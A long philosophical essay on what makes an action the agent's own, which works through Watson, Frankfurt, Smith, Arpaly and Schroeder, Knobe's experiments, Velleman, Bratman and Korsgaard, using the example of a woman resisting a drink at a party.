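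Watson therefore distinguishes two systems in a person, following Plato's division of the soul into rational and irrational parts. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if someone never had any inclination to do what she claimed to value, we would stop believing that she valued it. But they can differ, and Watson thinks that when they do, a person's own will can prevent her from doing what she most values.

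A person's desires can differ from her values in two ways. Sometimes she sees nothing good in what she wants. Watson's examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and a losing squash player who wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person does value what she wants but wants it out of proportion to its value. The woman at the party may think the wine is worthless to her, or she may think it would be pleasant but not worth breaking her resolution.

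On this theory, some bodily appetites can be the person's own. Watson points out that we value eating partly because we get hungry, and that we would lose something if we took all our nourishment in tasteless capsules. The theory also allows that feelings of conscience may be foreign to the person. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson says her aversion is as independent of her values as hunger is.

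Watson also needs to explain why values should represent the agent when higher-order desires do not. He answers that a person's values make up the standpoint from which she judges everything else. She can reject one of them only by relying on others, and if she rejected all of them she would have no standpoint left. This shows that an agent can't disown all her values together, but not that whenever one of her values conflicts with something she merely wants, the value has the better claim to be hers.

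Watson observes that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worth having only while the desire lasts. If the woman thought the wine a mistake both before the party and the morning after, the craving may have caused her to conclude that one glass was worth it. For this reason, Watson identifies a person's values with what she would say about a good life in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". Whether she drank from craving or by her own decision may therefore depend on facts that nobody at the party, including her, could observe.

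Watson later found a more serious problem. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he admitted that he had treated valuing something as the same as judging it to be best. People sometimes do something wholeheartedly and without regret because it is fun or thrilling, even though they think something else would be better. Suppose the woman stays at the party until four in the morning. She knows, and would say in any cool moment, that it would be wiser to go home, but she is enjoying herself too much to care. Watson's 1975 theory implies that she is driven by something other than her own values. But she isn't estranged from her desire to stay, and staying seems as fully her own as anything else she does that week.

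Frankfurt's remarks on love also suggest that what a person cares about may express her better than what she judges to be good. He thinks children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. He also notes that we reasonably take no interest in many things whose value we recognise. By caring he means more than wanting. Someone who cares about a friend wants to go on caring and would feel it as a failing if she stopped, whereas someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the desire. Watson could accept this by treating values as things a person cares about, but his theory would then be close to Frankfurt's again, with a commitment to one's own desires at its centre. Sharon Street instead distinguishes valuing from desiring by what valuing something commits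 a person to.

### A forgotten birthday

Both theories identify the agent with what she thinks when she reflects. Angela Smith argued in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) that this leaves out much that we ordinarily hold against people. In her opening example, she forgot a close friend's birthday. She did not choose or want to forget, and was mortified when she realised. Yet she felt she owed her friend an apology, and she thinks she was right to feel that way.

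Smith explains this by the connection between what we judge important and what we notice. If someone thinks that a friend matters, she should tend to remember things that matter to the friend, so forgetting them is some evidence that she does not take the friendship as seriously as she would claim. On what Smith calls the rational relations view, an attitude or a lapse belongs to a person in the relevant way if it reflects her evaluative judgements. It is then appropriate, at least in principle, to ask her to justify it. These judgements need not be conscious, and she may not be able to change them at will.

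Smith therefore ties attributability closely to responsibility. *In Defense of a Unified Account*, her reply to David Shoemaker, argues that what he calls "responsibility as attributability" is not a form of responsibility. She holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be answerable for it.

A lapse is often weak evidence of what someone judges. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday in the week of her father's funeral has not revealed that she thinks little of her friend, and Smith can agree, since grief explains the forgetting. Lapses with no particular explanation are harder to interpret. People with poor memories forget things they care about, and if we infer a judgement from every lapse, we risk using "judgement" as a name for whatever produced the behaviour. The parents Frankfurt describes raise a different difficulty. If they go on loving a child in whom they can see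 no merit, their love seems to express them very deeply, though it may not rest on any judgement they could defend.

On Smith's view, the absent-minded sip can be attributable to the woman even though she did not drink intentionally. If she had taken her resolution to stay sober seriously, she might have been expected to notice the glass in her hand. The sip is attributable to her if she failed to notice because staying sober didn't matter much to her, but not if twenty years of habit would have made her lift the glass however much she cared.

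The view treats the craving and the drinking separately. A purely physiological craving is like hunger or thirst, which it makes no sense to ask someone to justify. But it does make sense to ask the woman why she drank. Unless the craving was irresistible, her drinking suggests that she treated the relief as worth breaking her resolution, whatever she thought of the craving. Smith can therefore attribute the drinking to her where Frankfurt and Watson would hesitate.

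### Huckleberry Finn

In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to argue against identifying the agent with her considered judgements. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but believes this is wrong because Jim is someone else's property. His conscience torments him until he sets out to report Jim. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, and afterwards blames himself for being too weak to do right.

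On Frankfurt's 1971 theory, Huck seems to act against his will. He wants his desire to turn Jim in to prevail, but he acts on his sympathy for Jim instead. On Watson's theory, what Huck does conflicts with his valuational system. Both theories put his protection of Jim in the same category as the unwilling addict's relapse. But most readers admire Huck for protecting Jim, and they don't think his kindness merely happened to him.

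Arpaly and Schroeder propose that an agent deserves more praise for a good action, or more blame for a bad one, the better the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of her beliefs and desires. A well-integrated motive is deep, in that it tends to influence what she does in many situations, and it doesn't conflict with her other deep motives. Huck's sympathy for Jim has grown over weeks of travelling together, and it fits how he treats people generally. He picked up his belief that he should hand Jim over from the society around him and has never examined it. So the sympathy counts as more his own, even though he disapproves of it.

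Frankfurt has a partial reply. Later in the novel Huck writes a letter that would betray Jim, thinks about their friendship, says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears it up. By then he sides wholeheartedly with his sympathy, while still believing that acting on it is wrong. This is very like the cases that made Watson change his mind. But it doesn't help with the earlier scene, in which Huck already seems to deserve credit though he hasn't yet sided with his sympathy. Smith's theory does better there, because lying to the men reflects Huck's judgement that Jim matters, even though he can't put that judgement into words.

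The whole-self view has its own difficulty with people who are trying to change. Suppose the woman made her resolution only last week, after twenty years in which drinking shaped her friendships, her evenings and much of her conversation. Her desire to drink may then be better integrated with the rest of her than her desire to stop. If so, the view would attribute her drinking to her to a considerable degree and treat her resolution as less characteristic of her. That may describe her character accurately, but she could reasonably object that the resolution is her attempt to decide what kind of person to be, and that counting up her existing motives gives this attempt too little weight. If the craving had instead come on recently and clashed with nearly everything else she cared about, Arpaly and Schroeder could agree with Frankfurt that it is hardly hers.

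### Whose intuitions about the true self?

All these arguments rely on intuitions about examples. Psychologists have tested what produces such intuitions by asking people which parts of someone belong to the person's "true self". In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. The second study repeated this result and showed that the observers' own values affected their answers. The third found the same pattern whether the behaviour came from beliefs or from feelings.

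One case in this research concerns a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to assign the attraction to his true self, and conservatives the belief, although both groups had the same information about his desire and his view of it. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports separate experiments that connect the assumption that the true self is good with people's judgements about what someone values, whether he is happy, whether he is weak-willed, and whether he deserves praise or blame.

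Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings against the tradition that began with Frankfurt. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could get over it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as she rejected her craving, but few of us would call the aversion alien to her. Knobe concludes that our intuition about the first case came from the badness of taking heroin, not from her rejection of the desire.

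Knobe adds a case in which neither desire is better than the other. A student keeps reading late into the night about one subject, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should focus on another. He reports that most people find her true self in the late-night reading, the opposite of what the traditional view would predict. But the reader may suppose that she chose the second subject to please her parents, in which case Watson could say that her conclusion comes from her upbringing and not from her values. The late-night reading is also good evidence of a deep and lasting interest, so Arpaly and Schroeder would expect most people to find her true self there.

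If Knobe is right about the heroin cases, the unwilling addict is not strong evidence for Frankfurt's theory, though the theory may still be true. The experiments show how people assign desires to a true self, but not whether they do so correctly. Liberals and conservatives give conflicting answers about the same man, so some of these answers are wrong unless a person's true self varies with the observer.

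It is also unclear whether philosophers have a "true self" in mind when they call an action attributable to someone. People readily call a cruel remark typical of the man who made it, and find fault with him for it, even if they believe he is good deep down. If only good conduct could express a person, nobody could adopt bad ends, and unfavourable criticism of the kind Watson calls aretaic would always be mistaken.

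The findings cast doubt on some examples philosophers use. In *Free Agency*, Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. Watson presents him as estranged from his desires, and his theory implies that the desires do not reflect what the man values. Many readers today will think that the desires are really his and that the belief is foreign to him. If they would not say the same about the woman's craving, which she disowns just as firmly, they may only be approving of sex and disapproving of drink.

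## What in a mind could play the part of the agent?

A causal theorist might correctly explain how the woman's craving and her belief about what is in her glass make her drink. David Velleman argued in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) that such an explanation leaves out the woman. He called the causal theory "the standard story of action", a name many philosophers now use. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a desire for an end and a belief about the means "jointly cause an intention", and the intention causes the agent's body to move. Desires, beliefs and intentions all cause something in this story, but the agent seems to be only the place where it happens. Philosophers who write about free will discuss a similar complaint, which Runyan, in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, calls the "disappearing agent problem".

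### A quarrel with a friend

In Velleman's main example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking about it later, he realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had grown into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused his words, without compulsion or a freak accident like the climber's. Yet he may feel that he neither made the resolution nor carried it out, and he might say that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

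Velleman's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a person acts in the full sense, she takes part in what happens. She forms an intention in the light of her reasons, and she carries it out.
2. A person can disown any of the desires, beliefs and intentions in the standard story, and they can still cause her behaviour in the ordinary way.
3. When she disowns them, they cause her behaviour without her taking part.
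4. So their causing her behaviour does not amount to her taking part.

The conclusion follows, because if the man's grievances and resolution can have all their usual effects while he takes no part, then taking part must involve something more. The third premise is the doubtful one. Jennifer Hornsby points out in *Agency and Alienation* (2004) that Velleman himself says an agent participates in every action, in the sense that he does it. So the premise must be about a fuller kind of participation, which Velleman finds only in human action "par excellence".

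Adding one of Frankfurt's second-order volitions would not help, since a person can disown that too. Some philosophers add the agent herself, as a cause distinct from all the states and events in her. Velleman rejects this because he wants an account that fits a scientific view of the world, in which only states and events cause anything. He compares the problem of finding "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" to the mind-body problem of finding a mind among the workings of the body. To solve it, he looks for a mental state that does what we ordinarily say the agent does.

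### The desire to act in accordance with reasons

When someone deliberates, she steps back from her motives, asks which gives her the best reason to act, and sides with that one. She can side with a motive that feels weaker than the others, and she may act on it because she sided with it. Whatever plays her part must be able to judge any motive in this way, so Velleman thinks it can't be one of the motives she is judging.

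Velleman proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the part of the agent. Suppose a woman's craving is stronger than her concern for her health, but her health seems to her the better reason. Her desire to act in accordance with reasons reinforces her concern for her health, and together they outweigh the craving. Velleman thinks this is what we are describing when we say that she threw her weight behind her resolution.

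She can't disown this desire the way she disowns the craving. If she asked whether to go on caring about reasons, she would be looking for reasons for and against it because she still had the desire. She could lose the desire by falling asleep or getting very drunk, but then she would no longer be deliberating.

### Making sense of oneself

Velleman later described the agent's role as an aim of understanding oneself, because he wanted to explain what makes a consideration a reason, and an aim of acting on reasons takes reasons for granted. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) says that an agent wants to know what he is doing under a description that helps to explain why he is doing it. The agent gets this knowledge mainly by not doing anything until he knows he is going to do it. A reason for an action is then a consideration in light of which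 the action would make sense to him. If a man wonders why he is shopping for shoes, the thought "I'm buying shoes I don't need" makes his behaviour harder to understand, so it gives him a reason to stop.

Such reasons need not concern what an action will achieve. In one of Velleman's examples, someone explains why he isn't having wine by saying "Because I don't drink." This answer makes sense of his refusal by describing what sort of person he is. Velleman thinks theories that treat every reason as an end combined with a means can't properly account for answers like this.

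In the introduction to *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) adds that people's pictures of themselves are partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of oneself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make it true. If the woman at the party comes to think of herself as someone who doesn't drink, accepting a glass would puzzle her, so her aim of making sense of herself will support her resolution.

But after twenty years of parties, she may find it easier to think of herself as someone who always gives in. Drinking would then make sense to her, and the same aim would support the craving. Velleman could reply that she would understand herself less well overall, since she would also have to explain the broken resolution. Sometimes that will be true, but weakness is a familiar explanation for a broken resolution. A person can understand why she is doing something while seeing little reason to do it. According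 to a review of his later book *How We Get Along* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Velleman also thinks that an agent should aim to be intelligible to other people. Whether this would help her resist depends on whether her friends know her as a drinker.

Velleman thinks the aim of self-understanding is as hard to disown as the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He compares a person's understanding to the point between her eyes from which she sees, even when she is looking at that point in a mirror. Similarly, when she reflects on her drive to understand, that drive is already at work in her thinking. He had once suggested that the aim might belong to a system inside the person rather than to the person herself. He withdrew this suggestion in 2004 because she could deplore such a system from outside, as she might deplore the way her nose reacts to cats.

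He also conceded that being unable to step back from a drive is different from approving of it, and that this inability doesn't explain why anyone should treat what the drive favours as a reason. His new answer, taken from Nishiten Shah's work on belief, was that people accept a norm of doing what makes sense, and so endorse and regularise something they already do. This would explain why most people accept the norm. It is less helpful with someone who doesn't accept it, and the "shmagency" objection to constitutive aims is about roughly that kind of person.

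### Can a desire be an agent?

Alfred Mele replied to Velleman's 1992 paper in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a desire cannot be an agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. To say that a desire plays the agent's role is at best a metaphor. For Mele, a human agent is simply a human being who acts.

This objection does not seem decisive, since Velleman claims only that the aim is the agent "functionally speaking". A woman digests her dinner because her stomach digests it, and that does not make her stomach a person. But the desire does not itself decide in the way that the stomach digests. Velleman still has to show that when this desire adds its force to another motive, the woman is thereby deciding, and the fact that she can't disown the desire does not show this.

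Mele points out that people still take part, if defectively, when they act on motives they disown, and this counts against the third premise. His point is hard to deny in the case of the quarrel, where the man chose his words, heard himself say them and could have stopped. If he later told his friend that only his resentment had been speaking, the friend could fairly answer that the man himself had taken part too. So if "taking part" has its ordinary meaning, the third premise is false. If it means the fuller participation Velleman has in mind, the argument shows only that the standard story does not explain fuller participation, which Mele can accept. He thinks the story was meant to explain intentional action, and that self-controlled or wholehearted action is a further subject.

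In 2004 Velleman answered a different critique by Mele, who had questioned his focus on the best cases of action. Velleman replied that paradigm cases determine what the word "action" applies to, and that other cases count if they are close enough to the paradigms. He added that chewing gum raises few questions compared with choosing between possible futures for good reasons. This fairly defends his starting point, but it does not restore the third premise, because an agent may still take part in a case that falls short of a paradigm.

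Even so, the quarrel differs from a considered decision to end a friendship, and the standard story doesn't explain how. Hornsby agrees with Mele that an agent is a human being who acts, but she rejects the standard story altogether. She argues that if a story about states and events leaves the agent out, adding another state cannot put the agent back in. And if the agent is already present when she is depressed or addicted, as Velleman seems to allow, it is odd for her to be missing when nothing is wrong with her.

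Hornsby also thinks Velleman overlooks most of what people do. A woman puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper on her way to the bus. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, but her agency is not defective. Hornsby suggests that a person can be more or less of an agent in many respects, such as self-control, sensitivity to circumstances and wholeheartedness, and that no single state distinguishes real agency. That seems right about the woman buying her paper, but it leaves open whether something narrower, such as governing oneself, might have a more unified explanation.

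### Policies about one's own desires

Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard story does not explain self-governance, but he doesn't think the explanation needs a mental state that nobody could disown. His disagreement is reasonable, because an ambassador can represent her government even though it could recall her tomorrow. Similarly, a mental state might represent the woman because she has not disowned it, even if one day she will.

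Bratman developed his alternative from his earlier work on planning, in papers of 2000 and 2001 that he later collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007). In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he says that plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. If the woman plans to go to the party by train, she has to find out when the last train leaves, and she stops considering routes that need a car. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says that plans are subject to norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. Desires need not be consistent in this way, so she can rationally want both to go to the party and to stay at home, but she can't rationally plan to do both.

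A policy is a plan for a kind of situation that keeps coming up. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) adds that adult humans reflect on their motives and see themselves as agents who persist through long projects. A self-governing policy, as Bratman calls it, draws on all these abilities because it is a policy about how to treat one's own desires in deliberation. Hornsby's *Agency and Actions* (2004) explains that such a policy commits a person to treating a certain desired end as providing reasons when she deliberates about what to do, and to treating it that way because she has the policy.

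The woman's resolution not to drink is a policy about what to do. It becomes a self-governing policy if she also resolves not to count her desire for wine in favour of drinking, because she then takes a stand on the desire itself. Somebody else might keep the same resolution without taking such a stand, by weighing the pleasure of the wine every time and finding it too small.

Christopher Franklin, in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2017), summarises Bratman's first proposal. A decision is self-determined if it meets three conditions:

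- A desire causes the decision.
- The agent has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a reason in the deliberation that moves her.
- The agent is satisfied with that policy.

Suppose the woman turns down a glass because she wants to stay healthy. This desire causes her decision, so she meets the first condition. She meets the second if she has a policy of treating her health as a reason at parties and treats it as a reason now because of that policy. If she treats it as a reason only because her doctor is standing next to her, the policy plays no part in her decision.

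When she drinks out of craving, a desire also causes her action, but her policy is to give that desire no weight. So she fails the second condition, and Bratman can say that she acts intentionally without governing herself. The absent-minded sip fails too, since she doesn't deliberate.

Bratman means by "satisfaction" roughly that none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with this one in a way that undermines it. She might also have a policy of treating her hosts' pleasure as a reason to accept whatever they offer. If the two policies undermined each other at every party, she would not be satisfied with either, and neither would settle where she stands. This condition handles exhaustion better than Frankfurt's does. A woman who has given up on herself may have no inclination to change, but that does not mean she has a policy of treating her craving as a reason.

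Bratman later allowed ideals to play the same role as policies. Someone with an ideal of good citizenship, for example, gives weight to desires that promote it and discounts desires that tend to violate it. Unlike a policy, an ideal doesn't include an intention to do anything in particular, so acting against it is a less serious kind of inconsistency.

Bratman still has to explain why a policy should have more authority than the second-order desires that Watson dismissed as just more desires. His explanation draws on a tradition, going back to John Locke, in which psychological connections such as memory make someone the same person over time. If the woman refuses a drink in March because of a resolution she made in January, she understands her refusal as carrying out the resolution, and in January she was looking ahead to refusals like this one. Bratman thinks that self-governing policies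 have "authority to speak for the agent" because they help to create and support such connections and help to specify which desires count as reasons, not because they are of a higher order.

This would also explain why a week-old resolution could count as the woman's own stance despite her twenty years of drinking. It need not outweigh her old habits if its authority comes from how it organises what she does from now on.

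### Do people have such policies?

Hornsby doubts that many people have policies about what to treat as a reason. When we call someone considerate, we don't mean that she has a policy of treating other people's feelings as reasons, and of doing so because she has the policy. If she had a policy, it would probably be "Be considerate". Hornsby also thinks that following such policies would be mentally taxing and would make it harder to respond to the details of a situation. And if only actions that come from these policies were self-determined, a person's self-determination would seem to switch on and off during the day.

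The first doubt has some force against a general theory of self-governance, but much less in the woman's case. People who give up drinking often decide to stop treating their wish for a drink as a reason to have one. A policy can also make a difference without being in her thoughts. Plans filter options, so if hers is working well, she may not consider the wine at all, which should make the evening easier for her. But the more the policy works unnoticed, the harder it is to distinguish from a habit or a character trait. Hornsby prefers to explain self-determined action by a wide range of such things.

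Her deeper objection is that the standard story, which Bratman builds on, identifies actions with bodily movements. Someone who doesn't want to be disturbed may intentionally let the telephone ring, though she makes no movement that her desire could cause. Likewise, the woman may keep her resolution for a whole evening by letting the tray go past. Her wanting to stay sober explains this as well as it would explain her pouring a glass of wine into the sink. Hornsby concludes that such explanations show why a person did what she did, but don't identify which states inside her produced a movement.

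This is a good objection to any theory on which every intentional act is a movement, but it less clearly defeats Bratman's conditions, at least in Franklin's version, which applies them to decisions. A person can decide to let a tray go past. On evenings when she doesn't need to decide, her policy can still explain why she takes nothing. Bratman would then have to explain how a policy causes someone to do nothing, but causal explanations of things that don't happen are common outside the philosophy of action too, as when a drought explains why there was no harvest.

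### The addict, the philosopher and the glass of wine

Franklin sets two requirements for any theory that explains self-determined decisions in terms of states the agent identifies with. Such a state must lie behind every self-determined decision, and the theory must not imply that the agent identifies with states she is alienated from. He argues that Bratman's theory can't meet both requirements.

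He first argues against the idea that a state can speak for someone because it ties her life together over time. An unwilling addict's desire for cocaine can also connect his past and future psychologically, yet he is alienated from it. The woman's years of drinking have had similar effects. Bratman could reply that organising a life over time is the function of a policy but only a side effect of a craving. That difference is real, but he would still need to explain why having this function gives a state authority. The addict's case shows that the explanation can't just be that the state makes a life more continuous.

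Velleman adds to the difficulty in *Self to Self*, where he says philosophers sometimes confuse the qualities that give a person her sense of who she is with whatever makes her the same person over time. If the woman abandoned her resolution, she might feel that she no longer knew who she was, but she would still be the same person. Bratman can accept this and say only that her policies contribute to her continuity. But so do many other things, including some she would like to be rid of.

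The requirement of satisfaction might exclude the addict's desire, but Franklin answers that it would also exclude too many decisions that people make for themselves. In his example, Kevin is torn between spending his summer on philosophy and devoting it to his family. In a moment of awakening, he judges that devoting it to his family would be best, and he decides to do so on the basis of that judgement. The decision seems fully his own, although his conflict means that he had no policy on the matter with which he was satisfied. Saying that Kevin settles the conflict by deciding doesn't help. Bratman needs a state with which Kevin was already identified before he decided, since that state is supposed to explain why the decision was his.

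Bratman might appeal to Kevin's more general policies. Franklin stipulates that Kevin has no doubts about caring for both philosophy and his family, and is unsure only about how to spend the summer. If Kevin is satisfied with a policy of treating his family's needs as reasons, that policy may already support his wish to give them the summer. He would also have been governing himself if he had chosen philosophy, but this is no objection, because a self-governing person can have more than one option.

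The woman's considered decision to drink is harder for Bratman. She counts the pleasure of the wine as a reason, which she had resolved not to do. If her resolution still represents where she stands, she fails to govern herself even though she has thought it through and agrees with what she is doing. Bratman could say that she has revised her policy, since he holds that a person can re-examine and revise the stand she has taken. But a policy that she adopts with the glass in her hand and drops the next morning does very little to organize her life over time. If he counts it anyway, she could qualify as governing herself whenever her craving led her to make an exception before she drank.

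The woman might reasonably change her mind overnight about a decision that was entirely her own when she made it. This raises a doubt about Watson's appeal to a cool moment, which would suggest that whether the decision is her own depends on whether she could still stand by her reasoning the next day. It is difficult to find one desire or policy that represents her in all these cases. Christine Korsgaard looks instead at whether the woman as a whole stands behind what she does.

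## Why do Kantian constructivists require the agent to act as a whole?

Korsgaard (1999) argues in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* that a movement is a person's own action when it comes from her as a whole, "rather than from some force working on or in the person". The friend's elbow is a force working on the woman at the party. If a craving made her drink without her consent, it would be a force working in her. She would not be acting in either case.

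This demand for unity comes partly from Korsgaard's constructivism. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) suggests that a reason is a ground of belief or action endorsed by the person who believes or acts. Realists such as Derek Parfit think that reasons exist independently and that we discover them. Korsgaard finds it suspiciously lucky that we need reasons to decide and then find them around us, already weighted. "If reasons did not exist, we would have to invent them," she writes, and she thinks this is what we do. A realist may not be troubled by the coincidence, since nobody finds it suspicious that thirsty animals live near water. But if reasons get their force from laws that an agent gives herself, as Kant thought, then somebody has to give the laws, and it is hard to see how a mere succession of desires could do so.

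In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) contrasts two conceptions of agency. On the naturalistic conception, which includes Davidson's theory, someone is an agent when certain of his mental states cause his movements. On the normative conception, a person makes himself an agent by following certain principles. When we say that someone acted, we imply that his movement was his own activity and that we may treat it as expressing his identity. She argues that we need both conceptions to explain these two implications. On her view, a natural agent must unify himself to count as the cause of his movements, and he does so by conforming to the laws of reason. She can therefore accept that mental states cause actions while denying that this makes the actions his.

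### The city and the soul

People often describe temptation as a fight between reason and passion. Korsgaard calls this the combat model, and she finds it hard to say where the person is in the fight. If the woman drinks simply because her craving is stronger than her judgement, it isn't clear how her drinking differs from a blush or a spasm. If she instead stands apart from both forces and chooses between them by comparing their merits, she has already sided with reason, and it is puzzling how she could ever choose the craving.

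Korsgaard prefers a model from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city. Reason corresponds to the city's rulers, spirit (the part that feels anger and indignation) to the soldiers who enforce the rulers' decisions, and appetite to the farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply what the city needs. Plato argues for this division with the example of a thirsty person who refuses a drink because he judges it would be bad for him. His thirst urges him to drink, so some other part of him must be holding him back. Korsgaard thinks the division doesn't depend on such conflict. When nothing is wrong with the drink and he takes it, Plato says that his soul assents to the thirst as if answering a question. She therefore finds three stages in any deliberate action: appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision.

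A city goes through the same stages when its citizens ask for a road, the rulers agree to it and officials build it. Its constitution settles who may do what at each stage, which lets many people act as one. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless the attacker is a soldier following the rulers' orders. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett, 2011) gives a modern example. Canada demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology when its foreign minister makes the demand, but not when a Canadian pundit does. The minister can speak for Canada because of her office, and this would be true even if the pundit had a larger audience.

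This suggests a new answer to Watson's question about what gives a higher-order desire, or anything else in a person, the authority to speak for her. For Korsgaard, reason's authority comes from its role, not from its strength or level. She also denies that a person is identical with her reason. The woman identifies with her constitution, which gives reason the job of deciding.

A jury's acquittal stands even if evidence of guilt turns up later, and the winner of an election takes office even if a better candidate lost. Korsgaard concludes that these procedures have authority because citizens must have some procedure if they are to act together at all, and not just because of the quality of the results. The woman needs a procedure too, since she has only one body and can't both drink the wine and leave it in the glass.

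But people could also settle what to do by drawing lots, so this need does not show that an agent must choose on principle. Garnett points out that the comparison with a city is only an analogy and does not independently support that claim. Korsgaard argues for it separately, based on what it is for a person to regard a choice as hers.

### Choosing as somebody in particular

People usually choose as parents, nurses, friends or citizens rather than simply as rational beings. In the lectures published as *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), Korsgaard calls such a description a practical identity if the person values herself under it and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing in light of it. A nurse has reasons to turn up for the night shift that other people don't have. Most practical identities begin with accidents of birth or circumstance, and a person can give many of them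 up, but while she holds one, it gives her reasons to act on some of her desires and set others aside.

*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* explains that agents constitute or affirm a practical identity when they act. Suppose the woman resolved to stop drinking because she wants to be a mother her children can rely on. When she refuses a glass, she does what such a mother would do and also continues to be one. Her incentives come and go at each party, but the principle connects her refusals in March with her resolution in January, making them all part of one person's attempt to live a certain way.

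Velleman also thought that a person's picture of herself could give her reasons. But on his view, the woman might find it easiest to think of herself as someone who always gives in, and drinking would then make sense to her. Korsgaard can avoid this result. "Someone who always gives in" may describe the woman accurately, but it isn't a description under which she values herself, so it gives her no reason to drink. The difficulty returns if she also values herself as the life of the party. She then has two conflicting practical identities and has to decide how much each should count.

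On Korsgaard's view, a decision can be an agent's own even if nothing in the agent had settled the matter beforehand. Kevin, in Franklin's example, had no settled policy about how to spend his summer, which made his decision difficult for Bratman to explain. For Korsgaard, Kevin unifies himself in making the decision, provided he makes it on a principle.

### Willing for one occasion only

Kant calls the principle on which a person acts a maxim. In Korsgaard's version, a maxim includes an act and the end for which the person does it, such as drinking a glass of wine in order to relax. Willing a maxim as a universal law means treating the act as worth doing for that end in all relevantly similar circumstances. Korsgaard argues that nobody can will a maxim in any other way.

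Requiring a universal principle is less demanding than it sounds. The principle can be very specific, since anything that bears on the decision may go into it. It can also be what she calls provisionally universal, meaning that it applies to every case of a certain kind unless there is a good reason why not. "Striking a match produces a flame" is an example. If a match fails to light, we look for what made the difference, such as a gust of wind. With a merely general principle, we expect exceptions and don't look for an explanation when we meet one.

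Korsgaard gives the example of someone who becomes a doctor because she wants to. If everybody wanted to be a doctor and nothing else, the economy would collapse and nobody could practise medicine. Korsgaard therefore accepts that it is wrong to become a doctor simply because one wants to. The wish is only a provisionally universal reason, and the maxim must be revised to include society's need for doctors.

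Particularistic willing, by contrast, would be willing a maxim for this occasion alone, with no implications for any other. The person could discard the maxim after one use without needing a reason to change her mind. Someone who always does whatever she feels like is not willing in this way, because she follows a universal principle of treating her inclinations as reasons.

Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, repeats her argument that particularistic willing is impossible. It has roughly these steps:

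1. Someone who acts regards herself, and not the incentive that attracts her, as the cause of what she does.
2. She can do this only if she identifies with the principle on which she chooses between incentives. Otherwise the principle would be one more force inside her, and she would merely be watching it win.
3. If she willed particularistically, she would have no principle that reached beyond the present case.
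4. She would then have nothing to identify with except the incentive she was acting on, and this would change from one occasion to the next.
5. Nothing would distinguish her from whichever incentive was strongest at the moment. She would be "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
6. There would therefore be no agent to cause her movements, and they would not be actions.
7. So anyone who acts wills her maxims as universal laws.

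If the second step is right, it counts against Velleman's theory, because the desire to act in accordance with reasons that he appeals to looks like such an extra force. But Garnett doubts that step, because identifying with a higher-order desire means regarding it as expressing oneself, so an agent who does this is not merely watching the desire win. Korsgaard could answer that the agent might step back and see the desire as one more impulse. Garnett replies that the agent might equally step back from a principle and see her commitment to it as one more force.

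Korsgaard says elsewhere that a regress of this kind stops at principles that are constitutive of deciding. Garnett points out that she can't say so here, because the argument was supposed to show that acting on principle is constitutive of action. He seems right. Without some other way of showing that principles are special, the second step shows at most that an agent has to identify with something.

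Garnett's other objection concerns the fourth step. He takes from Frankfurt the example of a mother who has concluded that she ought to give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, and she keeps the child because she wants to be moved by her desire to keep this child. Her decision seems to express her very deeply, even though she need not want other mothers to act on similar desires, or want to act on one herself in the same position with another child.

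Korsgaard anticipates something like this in a footnote. She says that a particularistic willer cannot distinguish herself from her incentive by thinking "I am the one who acts on that incentive", because "that incentive" could only mean the one she is acting on now, which would make the thought empty. Garnett answers that a person can recognise something as a member of a kind and still want only that particular thing. For example, a child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but wants no other, even one exactly like it.

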